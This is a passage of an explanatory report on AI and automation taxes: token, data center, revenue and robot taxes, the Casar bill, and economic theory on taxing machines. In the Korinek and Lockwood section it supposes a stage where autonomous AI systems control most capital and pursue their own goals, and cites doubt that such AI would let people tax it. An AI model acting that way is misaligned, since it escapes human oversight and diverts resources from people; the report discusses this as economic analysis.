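A government could also reduce other tax breaks for automation. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor, suggested to a US senator's staff that companies should no longer be able to deduct interest on money they borrow to replace jobs with AI or robots. Tax authorities already audit interest deductions, but they would have to decide which loans paid for replacing workers and which paid for ordinary equipment. A company with enough cash could avoid the rule by not borrowing.

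### Compute and data centers

Data centers are large, fixed in place and connected to electricity meters, which makes them much easier to tax. A government could tax their operators' electricity use, chips or sales, or tax customers on the computing they use. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, thinks governments should consider such a tax to slow automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

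Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced a bill in August 2026 to charge data centers with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. To raise that much, the tax would have to cover 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year and owe $8.76 million.

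A data center's electricity use is a poor measure of the jobs its computers replace. Suppose the call center's chatbot used a tenth of a kilowatt-hour per inquiry, a deliberately high assumption. Its 1.08 million inquiries a year would use 108,000 kilowatt-hours, for a tax of $1,080, which is less than three months of payroll tax on one agent.

A data center tax would also fall on many uses that don't replace workers. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, objected that higher computing costs would slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). To exempt those uses, someone would have to sort the computing in each data center by purpose. Faivre and Cen give the example of a search engine whose results indirectly produce data that companies use to train AI. The electricity it uses could reasonably be classified either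 as AI use or as something else.

Operators could reduce their tax by running more efficient computers, keeping sites below the size threshold or building abroad. Greater efficiency would save electricity but raise less money for payments to displaced workers. Operators would probably pass some of the tax on to cloud customers, including businesses that use no AI.

Other proposals in Congress also target infrastructure. Senator Ron Wyden has circulated a draft that would tax the gross receipts (sales before costs are deducted) of US data center operators. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would fund help for workers by charging for AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly".

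### Why tokens are an uneven unit

Tokens measure the use of AI more closely, and AI companies already count them to bill their customers. Bill Gates, who backed a robot tax in 2017, now wants to tax both tokens and robots. In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes him as saying that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

But a token has no fixed size. Each AI model uses a program called a tokenizer to split text into pieces, and different tokenizers can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. The count also changes with the language. If one model turned an answer into 100 tokens and another turned the same answer into 150, a fixed tax per token would make the tax on that answer 50 percent higher for the second model.

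Token prices also differ between models. Suppose a basic model costs $0.50 per million tokens and an advanced one costs $25. A flat tax of $1 per million tokens would triple the price of the basic model but raise the price of the advanced one by only 4 percent. Firms would have a reason to switch to the advanced model, which might be better able to replace skilled workers. A 10 percent tax on the price would raise both prices by the same proportion, adding 5 cents to the basic model and $2.50 to the advanced one.

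Politicians have not always said clearly which kind of tax they mean. Bloomberg Government reports that Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data but gave no number. Even a hundredth of a cent per token would be $100 per million tokens, four times the price of the advanced model in the example. Dario Amodei's version is a percentage of sales. Andrew Yang, who wants an AI tax to help fund a universal basic income, called it a "token tax" in *Tax the Bots* but described it as 3 percent of revenue.

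### The academic case for a token tax

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), researchers at the University of Oxford, give the fullest defense of token taxes in their conference paper *Position*. They propose a percentage tax on what an AI company bills for tokens. Only companies with revenue above a threshold would pay, and rates could differ by model type and language. They call for more research on the tax, not its immediate adoption.

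They argue that a token tax has two advantages over a robot tax or a higher corporate tax. First, governments could collect it where the customer is, so moving the servers abroad would not help the company avoid it, and countries with no AI companies of their own would receive some of the revenue. Second, they think governments could enforce it through the cloud companies on whose computers the models run. The cloud company would audit the AI company in up to three stages:

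1. It compares the AI company's reported token count with its own records, without seeing how the model works.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average token use for that type of model. Norway has used a similar approach to limit tax evasion.
3. If that also fails, outside auditors get legal access to the model's inner workings so that they can count the tokens themselves.

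The paper rates token taxes "high" for ease of auditing, but it also says that the first two stages are unsolved technical problems. For now, auditors would have to rely on the third stage, which the researchers describe as a last resort because it exposes companies' intellectual property. An AI company could underreport tokens by splitting the same text differently or by leaving out hidden reasoning tokens, the text that some models generate while working on a problem but that users do not see. Some cloud companies also make AI models, and although the researchers would apply the same rules to them, these companies would be auditing their own tax.

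A percentage tax makes some of these problems less important. If the tax is 10 percent of the bill, an auditor can check customers' invoices without counting tokens. The tax then works more like a sales tax on AI services than a tax on units of AI work. It would still need another rule for AI that companies give away or include in a larger product.

Deciding which customers to tax is a bigger difficulty. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This follows the distinction in *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) between final AI services and productive investment. The exemption is meant to avoid discouraging investment in AI, but it would also leave the call center's chatbot untaxed. A student planning a vacation with AI would pay a tax that a company using AI to avoid hiring 90 people would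 not. Steyer's campaign instead wanted to tax large-scale corporate use, "not consumers".

The paper also compares token taxes with a tax on FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. If an AI company finds a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half as many steps, a FLOP tax falls by half. The researchers say a token tax would stay the same, which is true of a fixed tax per token but not necessarily of the percentage tax they propose. If competition makes the company cut its price from $1 to 50 cents, a 10 percent tax falls from 10 cents to 5. Even a fixed tax would shrink if the company found a way to produce the same answer in fewer tokens.

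Businesses that download a model and run it on their own machines may escape the tax altogether, because they buy no tokens and no cloud company keeps records of their use. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but neither exists at the scale needed. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, argues that large firms could run their own models or negotiate discounts, leaving smaller ones to bear more of the tax. Faivre and Cen think a low rate would give most companies little reason to build their own AI, and suggest an added tax on data centers to reduce the incentive further. A rate high enough to pay for a large new benefit would give companies much more reason to avoid the tax.

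### Revenue and excess profits

A tax on AI companies' revenue avoids counting tokens and uses accounts that tax authorities already examine. It also raises money before the companies make a profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, according to Ramzanali. *AI Tax Coming* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz's office has drafted a tax on AI company revenue that companies could not deduct from their taxable profits.

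AI revenue is hard to separate from other revenue. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a $30 office package without raising the price, the AI revenue could be anything from zero to several dollars. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would collect a one-time tax in company shares and require companies to separate their AI and non-AI businesses, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Separating them is easier for a company that sells only AI than for one that builds AI into search, advertising and email.

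A revenue tax can also take very different shares of profit from companies with the same sales. At a 3 percent rate, a company with $100 of sales and $95 of costs would owe $3, or 60 percent of its profit. A company with the same sales and $40 of costs would owe the same $3, or 5 percent of its profit. The tax can also build up along a supply chain. If a model developer charges a chatbot company $60, and the chatbot company charges its customer $100, a 3 percent tax on both sales comes to $4.80. A single company that did both jobs would owe $3, so companies could reduce the tax by merging. Companies that could raise prices would pass some of the tax on to customers.

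An excess profits tax applies only to profits above a normal return. Suppose a company has invested $10 billion and earns a profit of $3 billion. If lawmakers set the normal return at 8 percent, the first $800 million is exempt and the other $2.2 billion is excess profit. A 25 percent tax would raise $550 million. If the normal return were 15 percent, the tax would raise only $375 million. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a company could subtract losses from earlier years, which may be very large for AI companies.

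Owners would probably bear more of this tax than of a revenue tax, because a company that made only the normal return would owe nothing. Companies could still avoid it by inflating their costs or moving profits to affiliates abroad. If the tax covered only AI profits, they could also assign AI income to other parts of the business. Faivre and Cen suggest that companies report AI profits separately or earn them through a dedicated subsidiary. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* instead proposes higher tax rates for the most profitable companies in general, so governments wouldn't have to define AI. Those rates could also apply to companies that profit from using AI, while a tax on AI developers alone would affect them only through higher prices.

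### The Casar bill

The most detailed token tax before Congress is a bill led by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Its official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), shows that he introduced it on August 6. AI companies would pay the higher of two amounts:

- 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens they process
- 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies

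In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said that taxing the higher amount would stop companies from "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token". In his May article *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), he had suggested measuring tokens and computing power together to guard against this.

The bill is mostly a revenue tax, because the token calculation would rarely determine what a company owes if it charges normal prices. If a company sold $100 million worth of tokens for $100 million, the tax would be $2 million under the token calculation and $3 million under the revenue calculation. The token amount is higher only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the taxable revenue, which could happen when a company gives AI away or includes it cheaply in another product.

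These rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and rise when it is higher. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill uses a measure called U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe no jobs are available. This partly corrects for unemployment falling when people give up. But U-4 leaves out people who stop looking for other reasons, and it does not show whether AI caused the unemployment, so a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the tax.

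If the call center paid $1 million a year for its chatbot, the provider would owe $30,000 at the starting rate, about an eighth of the payroll tax on 40 agents, and might pass some of that on to the call center. The call center could instead run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, says the bill would then tax the company using the model if it used it "to reduce workforce costs". The call center now has ten more agents than before, so it could argue that it owes nothing.

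The money would fund jobs rather than a basic income. A new Work Protection Administration, named to echo the New Deal's Works Progress Administration, would give grants to states, local governments, schools and nonprofits to hire people in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health coverage and paid family leave. Up to 20 percent of the money could go to training. Casar called a small universal basic income "dystopic" and said Americans want to keep working.

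### What governments have enacted

Ramzanali sorts 34 ways to tax AI into six groups: ten taxes on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation, and five general tax reforms. Ramzanali, who has publicly supported the Casar bill, does not recommend any one approach. The list marks measures that policymakers have "proposed or enacted" but does not separate the proposals from the laws.

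| Option on the list | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data center electricity tax | Enacted | Virginia |
| Cloud computing tax | Enacted | Chicago |
| Digital services tax | Enacted | Many European countries |
| Value-added tax | Enacted | About 170 countries |
| Data center gross receipts tax | Proposed | Wyden's draft |
| Token tax | Proposed | Casar's bill, Steyer's plan |
| AI revenue tax | Proposed | Schatz's draft, Casar's bill |
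| Windfall profits tax | Proposed | Senator Mark Kelly's plan |

*抗衡AI取代人力 美國政界學界倡議徵稅方案* (方, 2026) describes the Chicago example and Kelly's plan. Kelly would also tax digital advertising revenue and the use of AI-generated data. The enacted taxes rely on electricity meters or sales records, and none requires an estimate of how many workers AI replaced. Digital services taxes and value-added taxes cover many businesses that have little to do with AI.

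Governments have more often given the industry tax breaks. Many US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax or reduce property taxes, and federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of certain equipment immediately. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though that covers their whole businesses, not just AI. Ohio and Utah have moved to limit incentives for data centers or attach conditions to them. Leddy reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who warns against blocking data centers, would end all the subsidies and expects companies to build the centers anyway. A state that ends a sales tax exemption for data center equipment can collect the money through its existing sales tax, without counting tokens or replaced jobs.

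## Does economic theory favor taxing machines?

Standard economic theory favors taxing what people earn or spend over taxing the machines that businesses use. In several models, the exception is a small tax on robots while automation is widening wage gaps. Economists disagree more about what to tax in an economy where AI does most of the work, because wages would then be a small share of the income available to tax.

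### The objection to taxing inputs

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should tax people's incomes or final purchases rather than inputs, the goods and equipment that firms use to make other things. This holds even if the government needs a lot of money and wants to redistribute it.

Suppose a warehouse can move its boxes with a robot that costs $100 a day or with workers who cost $105. Without a tax, it rents the robot. A 10 percent tax on robots raises the robot's price to $110, so the warehouse hires the workers. The government collects nothing, and society loses $5 a day, because the workers give up other jobs in which they would have produced $105 worth of goods to do a task the robot could have done for $100. With a tax on incomes or purchases instead, the warehouse would have kept the robot and avoided that loss.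 This assumes that the workers could find other jobs at the same pay. If they would otherwise be unemployed, hiring them costs society less than $105, and the tax may do no damage.

The theorem depends on three main conditions:

- The government can set a separate tax rate for every good and every type of labor.
- Firms make no pure profit that escapes tax.
- Prices reflect any harm that firms do to others.

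Each exception drops one of these conditions. If some profits escape tax, a tax on inputs can reach them indirectly, though taxing the profits directly is better. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) drops the condition about harm to others, on the grounds that automating firms reduce demand for their rivals' products. The main models of robot taxes drop the condition about separate tax rates for different kinds of workers, because a real income tax depends on how much people earn, not on whether they are warehouse workers or engineers.

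That limit alone does not justify a robot tax. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that governments should still leave inputs untaxed if machines do not change one group's wages relative to another's. A robot tax can help only if robots change relative wages and the income tax cannot fully correct for the change.

### Robot taxes that narrow wage gaps

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) divide workers into routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. "Robots" here means any technology that has both effects, so it could include software.

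Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $60. The clerk makes $800 in a 40-hour week, and the government wants to top up the pay of people who earn that much. But the engineer could earn $800 in about 13 hours and collect the same help. More generous help makes this more tempting, which limits how much the government can redistribute.

A robot tax makes employers willing to pay more for routine work and less for engineers who work with robots. If it raised the clerk's wage to $21 an hour and cut the engineer's to $58, the clerk would earn $840 a week, and the engineer would have to work 14.5 hours a week to earn the same. The government could then help clerks a little more before engineers started cutting their hours to qualify. A very low tax does this at almost no cost, because firms give up only the robots that are barely cheaper than workers. As the tax goes up, the cost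 rises faster than the benefit.

In the full model, people choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it. The 2020 revision of the paper, which a journal published in 2022, estimates the best robot tax for the United States at 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the third and zero after that. Older routine workers can't retrain, so helping them doesn't affect anyone's choice of occupation. But generous support for routine workers would give young people, who can still choose, less reason to learn other skills. The plan works only if people trust the government to stick to it, since each later government would be tempted to tax robots again to help the routine workers of its own time.

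These rates would raise little money for a universal payment. At 5.1 percent, the tax on a $100,000 robot is a single payment of $5,100, which is less than one year of payroll tax on a call center agent who earns $40,000. After the 2017 tax reform, the US tax system already amounted to a robot tax of about 1.8 percent, so by the third decade the best rate is lower than the present one. Rebelo and colleagues also reject Bill Gates's argument that the tax is needed to replace lost revenue, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

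Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar result without modeling how robots do their work. They imagine a tax that slightly reduces the number of robots, together with changes to the income tax that leave people at every point of the wage distribution as well off as before. If the government has money left over, the robot tax was too low. This method avoids having to decide how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. In simplified form, the best tax is:

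robot tax = income tax rate × (earnings ÷ spending on robots) × response of work to pay × widening of wage gaps

The last term is the percentage by which wage gaps widen when the number of robots rises by 1 percent. Suppose the marginal income tax rate is 30 percent, total earnings are 100 times spending on robots, the response of work to pay is one-third, and 1 percent more robots widen wage gaps by 0.004 percent. The best robot tax is then 0.3 × 100 × 1/3 × 0.004 = 0.04, or 4 percent. If spending on robots doubled while total earnings and the other figures stayed the same, the tax would fall to 2 percent, because each robot would have half as much effect on wages. The economists likewise conclude that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

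The April 2022 draft uses evidence on US industrial robots and estimates that the best robot tax is between 3.78 and 6.42 percent. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT News article on the journal version, gives a lower range of 1 to 3.7 percent. Werning said that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

Uwe Thuemmel's results are less favorable to the tax. Thuemmel (2018) found that the best US robot tax was positive but produced only small gains, which became negligible as robots got cheaper. The journal version, *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), concludes that a subsidy is best while robots are expensive and a tax once they are cheaper. Thuemmel's model includes low-paid manual workers as well as routine workers, many of whom earn mid-level wages. Raising routine wages therefore narrows the gap with the best-paid workers but can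 widen the gap with the worst-paid. Most of the possible gain comes from reforming the income tax, and a robot tax adds almost nothing. According to the Tinbergen Institute's *Taxing robots?*, Thuemmel does not recommend one.

In all three models, machines widen wage gaps and leave some work for people. Generative AI may not fit that description. If it mainly lowers the pay of well-paid office workers, it narrows wage gaps, and Costinot and Werning's formula would imply a subsidy. If AI can do nearly all work, taxing it can't raise anyone's wage much.

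### How much wage taxes could raise

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how a government should raise money if AI becomes that capable. They analyze two stages. In the first, people's work becomes less important, but people still own the capital and consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AI systems control most of the capital and use a growing share of output for their own purposes. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no input into the work.

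Wage taxes can never raise more than the total amount of wages. They also face a limit well before that, because people work less as the tax rate rises. If L is labor's share of output and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to their take-home pay, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

maximum revenue = L ÷ (1 + εL)

The tax rate that raises this amount is 1 ÷ (1 + εL). With ε at 0.5, the formulas give these results:

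| Labor's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

The tax rate that raises the most revenue approaches 100 percent as labor's share of income shrinks, but it applies to a tax base of almost zero. Such revenue-maximizing rates are upper limits, and rates anywhere near them would seriously harm workers.

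Wage tax revenue could still grow in dollars. If labor's share fell from 60 percent to 10 percent while the economy became ten times larger, the most that wage taxes could raise would roughly double. A government could then afford the same basic income as before, but not one that kept pace with the economy. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that total wages could rise or fall. They focus on shares because a payment that falls far behind average income does little to reduce inequality.

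### Taxing spending instead of investment

Both workers and owners pay a consumption tax. With a 25 percent sales tax, someone who has $100 to spend can buy $80 worth of goods and pays $20 in tax. The effect is the same as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. If AI shifts income from workers to owners, the government still collects tax when the owners spend that income.

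A tax on capital income also reaches owners, but it penalizes saving. At a 5 percent annual return, $100 grows to about $432 in 30 years. A 20 percent tax on the return cuts it to 4 percent, and the $100 grows to only about $324. The saver loses a quarter of what the money could have bought, while someone who spends the $100 at once loses nothing. A constant sales tax takes the same share of purchases in either case, so it gives people no reason to spend sooner. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, replacing a tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax can leave everyone better off, provided people can borrow freely and their relative earning power does not change over time.

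In the model, everyone receives an equal share of the revenue, effectively a universal basic income. These payments make the system progressive even though everyone faces the same tax rate. But the rate could be high. The paper estimates that raising all current US tax revenue, about a quarter of GDP, from consumption alone would take a 37.5 percent tax, before funding any new payment. High rates encourage people to evade the tax or to do work at home that they would otherwise pay for. Once these problems prevent the consumption tax from rising further, the model favors some tax on capital income too. Retirees could also reasonably object, since a higher sales tax would fall on savings from income that had already been taxed.

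Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to AI:

| Tax | What it falls on | When they would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | AI output that households buy | First stage, with businesses exempt |
| Digital services tax | Online services that households buy | First stage, through existing sales taxes or VAT |
| Robot services tax | Robot work for households, such as cleaning | First stage, when the customer pays |
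| Compute tax | Chips and data centers | Mainly second stage, on autonomous AI |
| Robot tax | Robots that produce other goods | Mainly second stage, on robots that AI owns |

The business exemption for token taxes, which Irwin and colleagues also propose, follows from the objection to taxing inputs. If a drug company paid tax on the tokens it used to search for new medicines, the tax would discourage research and raise the price of the medicines, and patients might then pay a second tax when they bought them. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

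Under a broad consumption tax, a call center that replaced its agents with a chatbot would owe no token tax, but the government would collect money when the owners spent their extra profit. If they reinvested it, the government would have to wait. This tax may be efficient over several decades, but it is little help to a government that needs to pay laid-off agents this year.

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Harvard Business School economist Weinzierl (2025) worries less about replacing tax revenue, which he thinks is the easier problem, than about people who have lost their careers. Most rich countries already tax consumption through a VAT, and even in the United States, tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Weinzierl suspects that a UBI would help people who have lost their careers only to a limited extent. He suggests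 that the government could instead subsidize work, including meaningful activities that now earn little or nothing.

Korinek and Lockwood base their reply on earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs. It found that governments should make payments depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as structure in their lives or a more stable society. If people already consider those benefits, they are better off choosing for themselves. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well people judge the value of a job.

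### Taxing rents and normal returns

The objection to taxing capital applies to the normal return but not to economic rent, the profit above it. If a data center needs a 10 percent return to be worth building and earns 30 percent, the government could in theory take most of the difference without stopping the project. In an AI economy, rents could come from land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets or monopoly power. As more income goes to capital, the government gains more from distinguishing rents from normal returns.

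One way to tax only rent is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct its whole investment at once but not its interest payments. Suppose the rate is 25 percent and a company invests $100. The deduction saves it $25, so its own cost is $75, and the government in effect becomes a partner with a 25 percent share. If the project brings in $110, the company pays $27.50 in tax and keeps $82.50. It earns 10 percent on its $75, the same return as with no tax. If the project brings in $150, the company earns 50 percent, again the same as with no tax, and the government receives $37.50, which includes a share of the rent.

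The deduction is worth nothing to a company with no profit, so the government would have to refund losses in cash, and many AI companies are making large losses. Rent is also hard to recognize after the fact. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion in AI, nine fail, and one ends up with $11 billion. Together they earned only 10 percent, though the winner alone appears to have made an enormous excess profit. If the government took everything above a 10 percent return from the winner, investors as a group would get back $1.1 billion of their $10 billion, and few would try again.

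### When AI controls the capital

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems own the capital and spend output on their own goals or on more data centers. People buy only a small share of output, so a sales tax reaches too little of the economy. The normal return on capital is then worth taxing, because little of it would otherwise benefit people.

The authors treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much wood to cut from a growing forest. Each year, the government takes a fraction τ of the AI's resources for people to consume, and the AI reinvests the rest. Let K be the starting capital and G the factor by which it grows each year after the AI's own spending. People's consumption in year t is:

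consumption = τG × [(1 − τ)G]^t × K

A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. The best choice depends on how much people value the future. Let β be the value today of a benefit that arrives next year, so that β = 0.96 means people discount it by 4 percent. If each 1 percent rise in consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the best tax is the one that maximizes:

ln τ + [β ÷ (1 − β)] × ln(1 − τ)

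The best tax rate is τ = 1 − β, or 4 percent. It doesn't depend on the growth rate because growth has two effects that cancel. Faster growth makes it more rewarding to leave capital with the AI, but it also makes people in the future richer, which weakens the case for waiting. The second effect is stronger under another common assumption, that people care more about evening out consumption over time. With growth of 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is then about 11 percent.

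The 4 percent rate is higher than it sounds because it applies to the whole stock of capital as well as the year's income. If $100 billion of AI capital grows to $120 billion in a year, the tax is $4.8 billion, or 24 percent of the gain.

Weinzierl points out that most countries already tax profits, dividends and capital gains. He argues that these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, a benefit that may outweigh the loss of investment they cause. He expects that benefit to grow if AI makes its owners extremely rich. He is more skeptical about taxing AI that people do not control, asking why it would "allow" people to tax it. The model does not address this question, since it assumes that people still run the tax system after losing control of the economy.

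### Which tax base would last?

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect income to move to the owners of physical capital, including chips and robots. In their model, production needs both machines and instructions for running them, which can come from people or AI software. Most of the income goes to whichever input is scarcer.

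Suppose a delivery company needs one robot and one copy of driving software for each route. At first, few companies sell good software, so they can charge a lot for it. Later, copies become almost free, but each extra copy is useless without another robot. Delivery companies therefore compete to rent robots, and the robots' owners receive most of the income. In the same way, the share of income that goes to AI software could rise sharply and then fall toward zero.

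Workers keep a stable share of income in the long run if some essential tasks still need people, but physical capital's share approaches 100 percent if AI can do every essential task. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps more than a capital tax, because AI ownership is so concentrated. In both cases, the token tax's effect then fades, while a capital tax continues to reduce inequality.

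They would use the capital tax to fund a UBI that rises with capital income, since a fixed payment would soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of ownership, could also work. They prefer it to the tax, partly because under the tax, owners would still hold all the capital and would have reasons to evade the tax and lobby for slower growth in the payment.

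Growiec and colleagues partly agree with Korinek and Lockwood. Both groups expect wage taxes to become less important if AI replaces most work, and both consider consumption taxes useful during the transition. They also agree that governments would have to tax capital directly if AI used much of the economy's output for its own purposes. They disagree mainly about the period before that, when people still own the machines. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on consumption taxes then, while Growiec and colleagues expect capital taxes to reduce inequality more.

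This disagreement comes largely from how the papers treat saving. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, people save less when the government taxes the return on their savings, so the economy has fewer machines later. Growiec and colleagues assume that capital keeps growing and do not calculate how much investment a tax would prevent, so a capital tax does better in their model, which leaves out its main drawback. They also judge policies by their effect on inequality, while Korinek and Lockwood weigh equality against total consumption. A consumption tax does better in Korinek and Lockwood's model when its rate can rise without limit, but their results support some tax on capital when the rate is limited.

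The two papers also define a token tax differently. Growiec and colleagues tax only the income from AI software, not the income from the chips that run it. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the customer's whole bill. If a household pays $20 for a chatbot, a 10 percent tax on the bill raises $2 whether most of the $20 goes to the software developer or to the owner of the chips. A tax on the developer's share alone would raise less as competition pushed down the price of software. It could keep raising money for longer if one company kept the best model to itself and continued to charge a high price, a possibility Growiec and colleagues leave open.

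## Would an automation tax stop firms from replacing too many workers?

A large enough automation tax would make firms replace fewer workers, but it is less certain that they now replace too many. Economists give two reasons to think they do. US tax law makes workers expensive compared with machines, and companies that lay people off bear only part of the loss when those people spend less. Cutting taxes on work would fix the tax bias better than taxing machines would. An automation tax is a suitable remedy for the spending problem, but the more it slows automation, the less money it raises for a universal basic income.

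### The tax advantage of machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) compares effective tax rates on workers and machines, which combine all applicable taxes and deductions. The rate on labor is the share of an employer's spending on a worker that the worker does not receive. The paper estimates this rate at 25.5 percent in the 2010s, or 33.5 percent after adding the government benefits that people lose when they work.

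The tax rate on equipment and software, measured as the share of an investment's return that goes in tax, fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and to 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. Companies normally deduct the cost of a machine over several years as it wears out, but Congress increasingly let them deduct it right away, which accounts for about half of the fall before 2017. Companies that borrow to buy machines can also deduct the interest, which sometimes turns the tax into a subsidy.

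Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a summary of the paper, presents smaller immediate deductions as a main solution. In 2025, Congress instead restored full immediate deductions for equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*. Research and development even receives a net subsidy, according to the Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment*. The Congressional Budget Office's 2026 estimate of the tax rate on new equipment, cited by Dynan and colleagues, is about 6 percent. The estimate and the 2020 paper use different methods, but both put the rate far below the rate on labor.

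Suppose a worker costs an employer $100 a day, of which $25.50 is tax and the remaining $74.50 is just enough to make the job worthwhile to the worker. An almost untaxed machine could do the same work for $95. The employer saves $5 by choosing the machine, but society spends $95 on work the person would have done for $74.50. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation" because it displaces people while barely raising productivity.

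### Lower payroll taxes or a tax on machines?

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that tax rates of 18.2 percent on labor and 26.7 percent on capital would raise the same revenue with the least harm. In the studies they relied on, workers and savers respond about equally to taxes, which by itself would justify similar rates. But people who lose their jobs typically earn around 15 percent less in the long run. The economists take this as a sign that employment is too low even without taxes, so they favor a lower rate on labor.

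Switching to those rates would raise employment by 4 percent in their model, or about 6.5 million jobs at today's employment level. Firms would then have no tax reason to automate too much, so an automation tax would be unnecessary. The gain in well-being is smaller, equivalent to 0.38 percent more consumption.

"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" proposes an automation tax as a fallback in case Congress leaves other taxes alone. The best rate would be about 10 percent, applied only to machines doing tasks in which people still have an advantage. Firms would then automate those tasks only if doing so cut costs by more than 10 percent. The paper estimates that employment would rise by 1.1 percent and output would fall by 0.1 percent.

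The paper also compares the tax cuts on equipment and software between 2000 and the mid-2010s with other reforms that would have cost the government the same amount:

| Reform | Change in employment | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| Lower taxes on equipment and software, as enacted | +1.0% | $162,851 |
| Lower taxes on labor | +3.6% | $45,954 |
| Lower taxes on capital, with an 11.4% automation tax | +2.4% | $67,316 |
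| Lower taxes on labor, higher taxes on capital | +5.1% | $32,378 |

Lower taxes on labor therefore create more jobs than an automation tax paired with lower taxes on capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent. But the government would have to replace about $1.8 trillion in revenue a year before paying for any new benefit. Social Security and Medicare would also no longer look like benefits workers earned through their contributions.

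The estimates depend heavily on how much people reduce their saving when taxes on capital rise. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the supply of capital grows by 0.65 percent when investors keep 1 percent more of their return. The economist Eric Zwick, whose comments appear with the paper, cited research that puts the figure between 6 and 14 percent. Another economist, Robert Hall, said if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be about 10 percent, which was the rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the evidence does not support such a strong response.

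Zwick also pointed to studies in which employment held steady or rose where companies used immediate deductions most. These findings are consistent with the model, in which lower taxes on capital also create jobs, but at a high cost per job. Lawrence Katz, the other commenter, cited French evidence that automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that workers freed from checkout duties can do other productive work.

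Katz doubted that officials could identify the tasks to tax, and Zwick expected the tax to create a lot of work for accountants. Acemoglu agreed that more thought was needed on whether an automation tax was practical. He said that if it wasn't, reducing excessive subsidies for capital and cutting payroll taxes would still help.

### The layoff trap

Companies might automate too much even if tax law treated workers and machines alike. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University argue that this could happen because laid-off workers are also customers. A company that replaces workers keeps all the savings, but its rivals bear most of the resulting loss in sales.

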